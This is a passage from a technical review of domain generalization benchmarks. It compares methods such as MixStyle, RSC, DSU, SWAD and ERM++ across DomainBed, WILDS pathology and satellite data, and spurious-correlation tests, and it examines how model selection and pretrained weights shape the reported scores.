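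Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, argue that DomainBed may underestimate how well many methods perform for a second reason. If a misleading cue also predicts the label in the validation data, models that rely on it score better in validation and are more likely to be selected. They tested this on Colored MNIST, where a digit's colour agrees with its label in 90% of cases in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. Its shape agrees with the label in 75% of cases in every domain.

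To build a fairer validation set, they first train a network to represent the features that help identify an image's domain once its label is known. In this case, the feature is colour. They then pair each validation image with the differently labelled image whose representation is most similar. A red digit of one class is paired with a red digit of the other, so colour predicts the label much less well. The procedure uses only source data.

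Changing the validation set this way, with no change to training, raised IRM's average over the three domains from 52.0% to 61.4% and ERM's from 51.5% to 58.2%. IRM's lead grew from 0.5 to 3.2 points, so ordinary validation had hidden much of IRM's advantage. When Li and colleagues also balanced the training batches, ERM reached 71.2% and overtook IRM, which reached 69.5%.

The objection is weaker for the photographic datasets. With oracle selection in the first DomainBed release, IRM averages 63.2% over the five datasets in the tables above, compared with 65.3% for ERM. If source validation were passing over good IRM models, selecting on target data should have found them. Li and colleagues' method, which balances both training and validation, also scored slightly below ERM on PACS and Office-Home.

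In reply to the general complaint, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing hyperparameters is itself a learning problem, at least as hard as fitting the model, so an algorithm that comes without a way to choose them is incomplete. This is the right standard for users of the method, since they have no target data to tune on. It is less fair as a test of whether an idea can work at all, and the balanced validation set shows that a better selection rule can be part of the method.

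Sensitivity to hyperparameters is also unlikely to explain MixStyle's weak results, since the method has few settings. Its Office-Home result may have suffered because one of them, the placement of the modules, was not tuned.

### Many classes and short training

Office-Home and DomainNet have far more classes than the other three datasets. MixStyle has its largest losses with ResNet-50 on these two, and RSC also does worst on them with either backbone. This may be because telling many classes apart depends on finer details of colour and texture, which MixStyle disturbs. With so many classes, the image MixStyle pairs with each input will also nearly always belong to another class. RSC mutes up to a third of the channels, and a network presumably needs more of them to separate the 345 classes of DomainNet than the seven of PACS.

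These explanations are incomplete, because IRM alters no features and still loses 7 points on DomainNet. Short training may also contribute. DomainBed's usual 5,000 steps amount to less than two passes through DomainNet, and Cha and colleagues found that training for 15,000 steps raised ERM's accuracy from 40.9% to 44.0%. A method that makes the training task harder will tend to lose more when training stops early. DSU was trained for 15,000 steps and finished only 1.2 points behind ERM.

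However, Cha and colleagues presumably trained MixStyle on the longer schedule too, and it still scored 34.0%. No experiment here varies the number of classes while keeping the number of images and training steps fixed, so their separate effects are unknown.

The longer schedule also explains most of the improvement in ERM's five-dataset average from 63.3% to 64.2%. ERM's accuracy on DomainNet rose by 3.1 points, which accounts for 0.6 of the 0.9 points gained in the average. Cha and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to their hyperparameter search.

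### SWAD

SWAD stands for stochastic weight averaging densely. It makes no assumption about style or causes, and changes neither the images nor the loss function. It looks instead for a flat region, where small changes to the network's weights leave the loss low. Cha and colleagues express this through the worst loss within a distance $\gamma$ of the weights $\theta$:

$$\hat{\mathcal E}^{\gamma}(\theta)=\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\gamma}\hat{\mathcal E}(\theta+\Delta).$$

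Suppose a network had a single weight and its training loss were low anywhere between 0 and 2. Ordinary training might stop at 1.9. If the loss on the target domain were low only between −0.3 and 1.7, a weight of 1.9 would fail there, while a weight of 1 would still work. In plots of the loss on PACS, Cha and colleagues found that ERM's solutions lay near the edge of a low-loss region and that averaged weights lay near its centre.

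SWAD finds the average as follows.

1. Train with a constant learning rate and regularly measure the loss on held-out source data.
2. Start averaging when the validation loss first fails to improve over three successive measurements.
3. Add the network's weights to the average after every training step.
4. Stop when the validation loss has stayed more than 30% above its starting value for six measurements in a row. On VLCS the limit is 20%.

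The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one. The older method, SWA, averages only a few snapshots over a fixed part of training. SWA with a constant learning rate reached an average accuracy of 81.6% across PACS and VLCS, compared with 83.0% for SWAD, or 82.2% when SWAD used only every hundredth step.

The theory gives less support than the experiments because its bound is too loose to put a useful limit on the error. Cha and colleagues prove that the target loss is at most the worst source loss at nearby weights, plus a term for the difference between domains and another for limited data. The loss in their analysis cannot exceed 1, but the domain term alone is close to 1 when the source and target images hardly overlap, as with photographs and sketches. The data term grows with the number of weights, and for a ResNet-50 on PACS it is above 50 even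 if the space of possible weights is only three times as wide as $\gamma$.

A better fit to the source domains doesn't fully explain SWAD's advantage. In a separate test on PACS, CutMix raised accuracy on unseen source images from 96.6% to 97.6% but lowered target accuracy from 85.3% to 83.8%. SWAD had almost the same source accuracy, 97.7%, but reached 87.1% on the target domains.

SWAD also improved on the re-run ERM on all five datasets, by 1.8 to 3.9 points. On DomainNet, however, longer training accounts for 3.1 points of SWAD's 5.6-point lead over DomainBed's ERM. Adding SWAD to CORAL raised the five-dataset average to 67.3%, only 0.4 points more than SWAD with ERM. Without SWAD, CORAL's lead over ERM was 1.2 points.

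### Scores since SWAD

Later methods that build on SWAD have added little to the ResNet-50 average. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* reports an average of 67.7% for its method combined with SWAD, with 89.0% on PACS and 46.3% on DomainNet. CCFP with SWAD reached 72.1% on Office-Home, 1.5 points above SWAD alone, and 53.0% on TerraIncognita, 3.0 points above.

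Researchers still use the same five datasets. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method, DCCL, outperforms leading earlier methods on them, even without domain labels. DCCL trains the network to give similar features to images of the same class from different domains, after strong augmentation. It also keeps those features close to the pretrained network's. Wei and colleagues had noticed that source and target images of the same class are scattered but still well connected in the pretrained network's features, and that this is not true of the features ERM learns.

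ResNet-50 no longer gives the highest scores on these datasets. In tests by Li, Wu and colleagues, a linear classifier on EVA, a pretrained network with a billion weights, reached 98.7% on PACS and 90.7% on Office-Home.

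## Hospitals, satellites and misleading correlations

The domains in PACS, the four methods' main benchmark, are artistic media. Camelyon17 uses hospitals and FMoW uses world regions, which are both closer to the domains that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended. Both datasets belong to WILDS, a collection whose distribution shifts occur in real use.

Camelyon17 contains about 456,000 patches, each 96 by 96 pixels, from microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients at five Dutch medical centres. The classifier has to decide whether a patch contains tumour. Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology*, point out that both classes are equally common at every hospital and that the diagnosis is objective. The shift is therefore mostly in appearance. Laboratories stain tissue with different strengths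 and procedures, and scanners reproduce colours differently.

FMoW has 141,696 satellite images in 62 categories of land use, taken over 16 years in five regions. The medium and viewpoint hardly vary, but the content does. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) notes that the mix of categories differs between Africa and the other regions, and that the test images are several years newer than the training images. Changing channel statistics can imitate haze or a different season, but not the differences between one country's schools and another's.

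### Scores and spreads

Liu and colleagues ran RSC, DSU and MixStyle on both datasets to compare them with their own method, XDomainMix. They took the ERM scores from earlier work and did not test CIRL. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the spread they report.

| Method | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 32.3 ± 1.3 |
| RSC | 77.0 ± 4.9 | 32.6 ± 0.5 |
| DSU | 69.6 ± 6.3 | 32.5 ± 0.6 |
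| MixStyle | 62.6 ± 6.3 | 32.9 ± 0.5 |
| XDomainMix | 80.9 ± 3.2 | 35.9 ± 0.8 |

The backbone was DenseNet-121, a convolutional network. It trained for two epochs from random weights on Camelyon17 and for five epochs from pretrained weights on FMoW. Liu and colleagues chose models by their accuracy on a validation domain separate from the training and test domains.

How much of the Camelyon17 ranking to believe depends on the number of runs behind each average. If the spreads $s_1$ and $s_2$ are standard deviations over $n$ runs, the difference between two averages has a standard error of

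$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{n}} .$$

RSC's lead of 14.4 points over MixStyle is about three standard errors with three runs and nearly six with ten, so it is probably real. RSC's 6.7-point gain over ERM and MixStyle's 7.7-point loss to ERM are each about 1.5 standard errors with three runs, which is weak evidence, and about 2.7 with ten, which is fairly good evidence. Even with ten runs, small differences in code could matter on a dataset this unstable, because the ERM score comes from another group's runs. DSU and ERM are indistinguishable.

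ERM, RSC, DSU and MixStyle score within 0.6 points of each other on FMoW, less than half of ERM's own spread. WILDS scores FMoW by accuracy in the region where a model does worst, which is presumably why all the figures are so low. Larger gains are still possible on this dataset, since XDomainMix beat ERM by 3.6 points and LISA, which mixes pairs of training images, beat it by 3.2.

Like RSC, XDomainMix sometimes discards features that help predict the class. It trains a second classifier to recognise the domain, then rates every feature by how much it contributes to the class score and to the domain score. It mixes only the domain-related features with those of images from other domains. With probability 0.2, it also discards the features that matter for both class and domain, whereas RSC would mute a strong feature whether or not it identifies the hospital. XDomainMix scored 3.9 points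 higher than RSC on Camelyon17, which may be due to chance, and 3.3 points higher on FMoW, which is less likely to be.

### Why another group scored 20 points higher

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed CSU, tested on Camelyon17 too, but held out each hospital in turn.

| Held-out hospital | ERM | MixStyle | pAdaIN | DSU | CSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 96.7 |
| 2 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 93.0 | 93.3 | 93.8 |
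| 3 | 89.5 | 93.0 | 94.7 | 91.7 | 94.2 |
| 4 | 96.2 | 95.0 | 95.2 | 96.4 | 95.5 |
| 5 | 94.6 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 94.4 | 95.5 |
| **Average** | 93.4 | 93.6 | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.1 |

ERM scores 93.4% here and 70.3% in Liu and colleagues' table. The choice of test hospital cannot explain the gap, because ERM reaches 89.5% even on the hardest one, but the set-ups differ in other ways. The standard WILDS split trains on three hospitals, while holding out one at a time leaves four for training. Zhang and colleagues usually use a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, while Liu and colleagues started from random weights.

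Zamanitajeddin and colleagues' results suggest that the amount of data is not the reason. They also held out one hospital at a time, and ERM scored 95.6% with a pretrained ResNet-50 and about 30 epochs of training. With only 1% of the images, it still scored 88.2%, far more than the network that Liu and colleagues trained from random weights on a much larger set. Pretraining is the most likely cause, although the longer training and the extra hospital could contribute.

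The stronger set-up leaves any method less room to improve. MixStyle's average gain is 0.2 points and DSU's is 1.1. Most of the benefit comes from hospital 3, where ERM is weakest. MixStyle gains 3.5 points there but loses 1.2 on hospital 4 and 1.9 on hospital 5. Zhang and colleagues report no spreads, so gains of a point or less could be noise.

### Stain colour and diagnosis

Stain and scanner differences look like style because they affect the whole image in much the same way. A stronger dye or a scanner that produces warmer colours shifts and rescales the colours without moving the cells, so changing the mean and standard deviation of each channel should imitate this quite well. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues found that scores were consistently among the highest for two of the five Camelyon17 hospitals when they were held out, presumably because the same scanner digitised the slides of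 both.

But colour also carries diagnostic information. The usual stain combines haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, with eosin, which turns most other tissue pink. A patch crowded with tumour nuclei tends to be more purple than normal tissue from the same slide, so its channel means depend on the diagnosis as well as the laboratory. MixStyle can give a tumour patch the statistics of a normal one while keeping the label "tumour". When the two classes are equally common, about half of all patches are paired with a patch from the other class.

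DSU should do less damage, because it centres its noise on the patch's own statistics. It scored higher than MixStyle in both comparisons on Camelyon17, by 7.0 and 0.9 points. However, pAdaIN, which swaps statistics completely between images as MixStyle does at its strongest, scored slightly higher than DSU in Zhang and colleagues' test. Mismatched labels are therefore a plausible but unproven reason for the poor result Liu and colleagues reported for MixStyle.

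Stain augmentation, the pathology version of style augmentation, separates an image into its stain components, changes them at random and recombines them. It varies colour in the ways that colour differs between laboratories, whereas DSU varies every channel independently. Stain normalisation instead reduces colour variation by matching the colours of every image to one reference slide.

Zamanitajeddin and colleagues compared both techniques with 28 other algorithms, using an extension of DomainBed and selecting models on source data. They included RSC, but not MixStyle, DSU or CIRL. They also tested CausIRL, which is a different method from CIRL. Besides Camelyon17, they used two datasets, MIDOG22 and HISTOPANTUM. Models had to tell dividing cells from lookalikes in five kinds of human and canine tumour in MIDOG22, and find tumour tissue in four kinds of cancer in HISTOPANTUM. The table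 gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Camelyon17 | MIDOG22 | HISTOPANTUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.6 | 79.1 | 76.8 |
| RSC | 94.1 | 78.8 | 76.6 |
| Stain normalisation | 93.3 | 77.8 | 84.4 |
| Stain augmentation | 96.4 | 79.9 | 85.9 |

RSC scores 1.5 points below ERM on Camelyon17, with spreads of 0.1 points or less. Its apparent gain in Liu and colleagues' runs therefore doesn't carry over to a pretrained network. On MIDOG22, RSC reached an F1 score of 75.7, against 74.7 for ERM. F1 combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that are correct. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023), an earlier comparison on MIDOG22, likewise places RSC just behind stain augmentation by F1. With 30% of the MIDOG22 images, however, RSC's F1 score was 70.2, below ERM's 72.6.

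Stain augmentation gains 9.1 points on HISTOPANTUM, but robustness to colour may not be the only reason. ERM scored 87.1% when trained on only 3% of the images, ten points more than when trained on all of them and slightly more than stain augmentation scored on the same small set. ERM seems to have overfitted to the source cancers during long training on many similar patches, and augmentation may have helped mainly by preventing that.

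Normalisation gives mixed evidence about whether colour matters for the diagnosis. It lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on the full Camelyon17 dataset, as expected if it removed useful colour, but raised accuracy by 3.8 points with 1% of the data. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues warn that normalisation can be unstable in practice, which could explain the loss even if colour doesn't help diagnosis.

MIDOG22 includes shifts that changing colours cannot address. The proportion of dividing cells varies between domains, the tumours themselves look different, and pathologists disagree about the labels. Stain augmentation gained only 0.8 points there.

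### Cues that reverse at test time

In Camelyon17, the colours typical of a hospital's slides do not make either diagnosis more likely, because both diagnoses are equally common at every hospital. ERM faces a harder case when a cue agrees with the label in the source domains but disagrees with it in the target. Ignoring the cue should help most in that case.

Colored MNIST is the simplest example, because colour usually agrees with the label in two of its domains but in only 10% of cases in the third. *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists an average accuracy of 51.7% for RSC and 51.5% for ERM.

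A classifier that always follows the more reliable cue in its training data would be expected to produce those averages. With the 10% domain held out, colour gives the correct label for 85% of the source images and shape for 75%, so the classifier follows colour and scores 10% on the target. With either of the other domains held out, colour is correct for only about half of the source images, so the classifier follows shape and scores up to 75%. The average of 75, 75 and 10 is 53.3%, and real networks fall slightly short of it. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, warn that averages over domains can hide failure in the worst one, and an average just above 50% here probably includes a score near 10%.

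RSC should help when the 10% domain is held out, as it did in the worked example with shape and style, because colour is then the stronger cue in the source domains. It does not help, either because muting colour does not make a real network learn more from shape, or because validation on source data undoes the effect by favouring models that follow colour.

In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) created similar reversals in medical records. They compared ERM with seven methods, including IRM and CORAL but none of the four that perturb or mute features. One task was to predict death in hospital from a patient's first 48 hours of hospital data. The training data came from intensive care units in three regions of the United States, and the test data came from the South. The score was AUROC, the probability that a model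 ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, so guessing gives 0.5.

On the original records, ERM scored 0.879, about as well as models trained with data from the South, so the South was hardly a new domain. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues then added a false cue, a copy of the outcome with some of its values flipped. In the South they flipped 90% of the values, so the cue usually indicated the wrong outcome.

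| Values flipped in training, on average | ERM | Best of the other seven methods | ERM without the false cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.400 | 0.879 |
| 30% | 0.694 | 0.726 | 0.879 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.879 |

The best method gained almost 0.1 over ERM when the cue was most misleading, but still did worse than guessing. With a moderate cue the gains were small, and with an uninformative one there was little room to improve on ERM.

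Better model selection helped far more. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues repeated the test with a separate validation domain in which the cue was uninformative. With 10% of training values flipped, this raised ERM's score from 0.305 to 0.678, and the best method reached 0.733. Making the training regions differ more also helped, raising ERM's score from 0.388 to 0.556 in a similar test with a corrupted measurement of body weight.

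They also tried a more realistic distortion, removing patients so that death was much more common among men in the training data and among women in the test region. No method consistently beat ERM. Giving the models each patient's gender lowered ERM's score from 0.766 to 0.652, because the models could then directly use the misleading association between gender and death.

The chest X-ray test used two American collections for training, a third for validation and one from outside the United States for testing. When predicting eight findings at once, ERM scored 0.862 and the best other method 0.857. A model trained on the test collection itself reached 0.894, so the shift did lower performance, but none of the methods reduced its effect. On pneumonia alone, CORAL scored 0.756 and ERM 0.718, though this gap was smaller than ERM's standard deviation of 0.053.

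### Dogs on the wrong background

Spawrious applies the same idea to realistic pictures. Lynch and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate about 152,000 images of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, and used a captioning model to discard pictures without a visible dog. In the one-to-one tests, each breed appears on its own background in 97% of the images in one source domain and 87% in the other. In the remaining images, all four breeds share a background. At test time, each breed appears on a background that was paired with another breed in training.

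The many-to-many tests link pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds. In the hardest version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches and in snow during training, and labradors and corgis only in mountains and deserts. At test time, the pairs swap backgrounds. No training image breaks the link, so the training data contains no evidence that the background is a misleading guide to the pair.

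With a pretrained ResNet-18, Lynch and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Method | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, hard | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.7 | 47.0 | 63.1 |
| IRM | 63.8 | 44.5 | 60.6 |
| CORAL | 72.2 | 56.5 | 70.8 |
| MMD-AAE | 72.6 | 58.3 | 71.9 |

MMD-AAE and CORAL both align features across the source domains. MMD-AAE gains 8.8 points over ERM, and CORAL gains 7.7, compared with 1.2 on the five DomainBed datasets. Whether a method appears useful can therefore depend on the benchmark. IRM does worse than ERM, although it was designed for misleading correlations.

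Lynch and colleagues did not test MixStyle, DSU, RSC or CIRL. MixStyle and DSU might partly disturb this cue, since snow and jungle differ in colour and brightness. CIRL's amplitude mixing would preserve the outlines of trees and dunes.

### When source and target accuracy rise together

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most standard benchmarks cannot detect the harm from misleading cues, so ERM's strong results on them do not show that such cues rarely matter. On many of these benchmarks, models with higher source accuracy also have higher target accuracy, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. If a shift made relying on a misleading cue harmful, models that used the cue to improve on the sources would do worse on the target.

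A simple calculation shows when this happens. Suppose a model follows the cue on a share $r$ of images and a stable feature on the rest. The feature is right with probability $b$ in every domain. The cue is right with probability $a$ in the sources and $a'$ in the target. Then

$$\text{source accuracy} = b + r(a-b), \qquad \text{target accuracy} = b + r(a'-b).$$

As $r$ varies between models, target accuracy changes by $(a'-b)/(a-b)$ points for every point of source accuracy. ERM tends to rely on the cue when $a > b$. In that case, the slope is negative only if $a' < b$, meaning that the cue is less reliable than the stable feature in the target.

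In Colored MNIST with the 10% domain held out, $a$ is 85%, $b$ is 75% and $a'$ is 10%. Following colour loses 6.5 points on the target for each point it gains on the sources. If colour were right 80% of the time in the target, it would instead gain half a point there for each point gained on the sources. Colour would still be less reliable in the target than in the sources, but a method that removed it would score lower than ERM.

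*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on misleading correlations, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. An audit of leading datasets found accuracy on the line in most of them. To build better benchmarks, the paper recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that abruptly change a correlation.

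Removing misleading cues would not have raised the score on a benchmark of this kind, so a tie with ERM does not show that a method fails to remove them, although the DomainBed results are often read that way. For the same reason, the gains that the MixStyle, DSU and RSC papers report on these benchmarks are no evidence that the network has stopped using a misleading cue.

A positive correlation between source and target accuracy can also mislead. Models differ in how well they recognise the stable feature, and those that recognise it better are more accurate on both source and target. If these differences are large, they can hide the harm from relying on the cue.

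Mixing different kinds of test images can hide it too. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, a gradient-based search for groups of target images on which accuracy on the line breaks down, and found such groups in widely used benchmarks. The groups were semantically coherent, so they are less likely to be chance results of searching many possible subsets. A benchmark's overall accuracy can therefore favour ERM even when the benchmark contains a recognisable kind of image on which higher source accuracy no longer helps.

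## The part played by pretrained weights

A benchmark score also depends on what the backbone learned before it saw any source domain. Comparing two ways of training helps to separate this from what the network learns from the source data. Linear probing keeps the pretrained backbone fixed and trains only the last layer. Full fine-tuning starts from the same weights but updates the whole network. With pretrained weights $\theta_0$, features $\Phi_\theta(x)$ and a last layer $W$, the two solve

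$$\text{probing: }\min_{W}\sum_i \ell\big(W\Phi_{\theta_0}(x_i),y_i\big), \qquad \text{fine-tuning: }\min_{W,\theta}\sum_i \ell\big(W\Phi_{\theta}(x_i),y_i\big)\ \text{ starting from }\theta_0 .$$

Linear probing uses the source images only to learn how to weight the pretrained features, which stay fixed. If probing scores as well as fine-tuning on the target domain, updating the features with source data had no net benefit there.

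### Linear probing against fine-tuning

Yu and colleagues compared the two on a ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs. They used ERM both times and chose hyperparameters on source data.

| Dataset | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 67.3 | 85.3 |
| VLCS | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| Office-Home | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| NICO++ | 74.1 | 76.1 |
| DomainNet | 32.6 | 41.5 |

On Office-Home, linear probing scores 2.4 points higher than fine-tuning. The lead depends on which fine-tuned run is used, since fine-tuned ERM scored about 67.5% on this dataset in two other DomainBed comparisons. But even a tie would mean that most of the score comes from pretraining.

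Results on PACS look very different because three of its domains are far from photographs. Fine-tuning beats linear probing by 31 points on sketches, 27 on cartoons and 14 on paintings. On photographs, linear probing is slightly ahead, with 97.7% against 97.4%.

Yu and colleagues measured each domain's distance from ImageNet with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the network features of two sets of images. In Office-Home, the distance is 57 for real-world images, 62 for art, 78 for product images and 92 for clipart. Linear probing beats fine-tuning on the first three and trails it by less than a point on clipart. In PACS, the distance is 128 for paintings, 149 for cartoons and 210 for sketches, and fine-tuning's advantage grows in the same order.

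They also froze the first one, two or three stages of the ResNet and fine-tuned the rest. On four test domains that resemble ImageNet, including the real-world images of Office-Home and DomainNet, accuracy rose as they froze more stages.

Yu and colleagues interpret this as test information leaking through the pretrained weights. They acknowledge that fine-tuning can also damage useful features. That damage could make probing outperform fine-tuning even without a leak. The distinction matters because a leak is a fault in the benchmark, while a better training method could prevent the damage.

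### Rankings with self-supervised weights

Self-supervised pretraining uses images without their labels. MoCo, for example, trains a network to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image. With MoCo-v2 weights, the order on Office-Home reverses, and fine-tuning scores 57.3% against 43.4% for linear probing. A larger network alone does not reverse the order. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, linear probing leads by 0.6 points with supervised weights but trails by 7.0 points with MoCo-v3 weights.

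Yu and colleagues conclude that self-supervised weights leak less. That is plausible, since the weights contain no information from ImageNet's labels, but the reversal is weak evidence for it because self-supervised features may just be harder for a linear layer to use. Probing reached only 11.8% on Office-Home with weights from SimCLR, another self-supervised method.

They re-ranked ten algorithms with self-supervised weights, holding out two domains at a time on DomainNet and NICO++. RSC is the only one of the four methods on these leaderboards. The scores are averages over the five datasets above.

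| Pretrained weights | ERM | RSC | SWAD | RSC's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supervised, ResNet-50 (old leaderboard) | 69.6 | 69.0 | 72.9 | 7th |
| MoCo-v2, ResNet-50 | 65.7 | 67.9 | 69.0 | 2nd |
| MoCo-v3, ViT-B/16 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 73.8 | 2nd |

With MoCo-v2, RSC beats ERM on all five datasets, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. Its second place with the transformer is much weaker evidence that it helps, because the algorithms ranked second to seventh are within 0.4 points of each other and RSC's lead over ERM comes entirely from PACS. SWAD, which averages weights during training, ranks first on every leaderboard.

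The change of weights may not be the only reason for RSC's rise. The old DomainNet scores come from 5,000 training steps and the new ones from 15,000, and RSC trailed ERM by 2.0 points there under the shorter schedule. The comparison on NICO++ is cleaner because Yu and colleagues ran both versions themselves. RSC's lead over ERM on NICO++ grew from 0.6 points with supervised weights to 3.1 with MoCo-v2.

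To support the new leaderboards, they report that the rankings agree better with those of networks trained from random weights than the rankings from supervised weights do. The rank correlation is 0.58 for MoCo-v2 and 0.60 for MoCo-v3, compared with 0.26 for supervised weights. With ten algorithms, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

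### ERM++, a tuned baseline

Even with ordinary ERM, the choice of pretrained weights and the details of fine-tuning can matter more than the choice of method. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) improved the baseline without adding a loss term or an assumption about domains. It first trains only the last layer for several hundred steps, so that the layer's large initial errors do not disturb the backbone. It then trains the whole network until accuracy on source validation data stops improving, and averages the weights over training. Finally, it repeats the training for the same number of steps on all the source data, including the validation part.

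ERM++ averaged 68.9% with a ResNet-50 on the five DomainBed datasets (PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, TerraIncognita and DomainNet), compared with 64.2% for the re-run ERM baseline and 66.9% for SWAD. The table shows the results when Teterwak and colleagues removed one component at a time.

| Component removed | Five-dataset average |
|---|---|
| none | 68.9 |
| weight averaging | 65.9 |
| better pretrained weights | 67.6 |
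| retraining on all source data | 67.7 |
| updating batch normalisation statistics | 68.3 |
| automatic training length | 68.4 |
| training the last layer first | 68.7 |

Weight averaging matters most, and its effect may be larger than the table suggests, because the five scores in that row average 63.9, not the 65.9 listed.

The better weights come from AugMix, which trains a network on ImageNet to give consistent predictions for altered versions of a picture. This training resembles what MixStyle and CIRL do, but it happens before the network is trained on any source domain. Another set of ResNet-50 weights, A1, is more accurate than AugMix on ImageNet (80.4% against 79.0%) but averaged 62.3% on the five datasets, compared with 68.4% for AugMix in the same test. This 6-point difference between two sets of weights for the same network is larger than RSC's or MixStyle's average gain over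 ERM in any DomainBed comparison.

ERM++ reached 89.8% on PACS, close to the 90.12% published for CIRL with the same architecture. The two papers used different protocols and pretrained weights, so the scores can't be used to rank the methods. However, the ERM++ result shows that a network can reach nearly 90% without using a causal model or altering its feature statistics.

Other methods also add less to a better baseline. MIRO, which keeps a network's features close to the pretrained ones, improved ERM by 1.7 points but ERM++ by only 0.5.

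### Linear classifiers on CLIP and DINO features

Linear probing used to do badly on PACS, but newer backbones have changed that. CLIP learns from 400 million images by matching each one with its caption. DINOv2 learns from 142 million images without captions or labels, and DINOv3 is its successor. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) freezes these networks and trains a linear classifier on the pooled source domains of PACS. It then trains a second classifier that also receives a short description of the style, such as "a pencil sketch".

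| Frozen backbone | Image only | Image and description |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 95.0 | 95.4 |
| CLIP, large | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| DINOv2, small | 87.6 | 89.0 |
| DINOv2, large | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| DINOv3, small | 91.7 | 93.3 |
| DINOv3, large | 95.4 | 96.2 |

Plain pooling on the small CLIP model scores nearly 28 points higher than Yu and colleagues' linear probe on a ResNet-50. The large CLIP model scores 98.6%, the same as PromptStyler, a specialised method. DINOv2 is self-supervised, so pretraining without labels no longer guarantees a poor linear-probe score.

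The description of the style helps less as the models grow. Zhu and colleagues give a theoretical reason. Let $f_{\text{pool}}$ be the best possible classifier that sees only the image $X$, and $f_{\text{DI}}$ the best that also sees domain information $M$. The margin $\gamma$ is the difference between the probabilities of the two likeliest classes once $X$ and $M$ are known. The error rates $R$ of the two classifiers then satisfy

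$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(X,M)\,\mathbb{1}\{f_{\text{pool}}\neq f_{\text{DI}}\}\big] \;\le\; R_{\text{pool}}-R_{\text{DI}} \;\le\; P\big(f_{\text{pool}}\neq f_{\text{DI}}\big).$$

Domain information can therefore lower the best possible error only on inputs where it changes the best answer. It hardly ever does in PACS, because a drawing of an elephant shows an elephant whatever the domain. Any gain must come from making up for a classifier that is too simple to use the image fully. In this linear set-up, the description can only add a fixed amount to each class's score for a whole domain. That might correct a tendency to call too many sketches dogs, but there is less to correct when the features are better, so the description helps less.

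The result is very different when the best answer depends on the domain. Zhu and colleagues also predicted how individual people would rate the sentiment of a sentence, treating each person as a separate domain. The raters often disagreed, and adding their demographic profiles raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%.

### Whether pretraining already covered the target styles

A high score for CLIP on sketches shows generalisation from photographs to sketches only if CLIP saw few sketches in training. CLIP's training images are not public, so Teterwak and colleagues, in their work on ERM++, searched a similar public collection, LAION-400M. They found the nearest match there for 200 images from each benchmark and checked by eye whether each pair showed the same picture. The table also gives CLIP's "zero-shot" accuracy, where it picks the class name that best matches the image without any training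 on the benchmark, and the accuracy of ERM++ from three sets of initial weights.

| Dataset | Duplicates found | CLIP, zero-shot | ERM++, ResNet-50 | ERM++, CLIP | ERM++, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9% | 96.1 | 89.8 | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| Office-Home | 8% | 82.3 | 74.7 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| DomainNet | 7.5% | 57.7 | 50.8 | 61.1 | 59.8 |
| TerraIncognita | 0% | 23.1 | 51.2 | 59.5 | 67.4 |
| FMoW satellite images | 0% | 19.7 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
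| WILDS tumour patches | 0% | 55.3 | 89.4 | 93.7 | 95.9 |

Duplicates explain little of CLIP's 96.1% zero-shot accuracy on PACS. Even if CLIP classified all the duplicates, which are 9% of the images, correctly from memory, it would still have to classify 95.7% of the other images correctly to reach that score.

Familiarity with the style is a better explanation. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) distinguishes between pretraining on the test images and pretraining on other images from the same domain. It used a classifier to split a deduplicated LAION-400M into 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, such as drawings and paintings. A CLIP model trained only on the natural images did significantly worse on renditions, including DomainNet's paintings, clipart, sketches and quickdraw pictures. The paper concludes that the original CLIP's success on renditions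 came from having seen the domain, not from an intrinsic ability to generalise.

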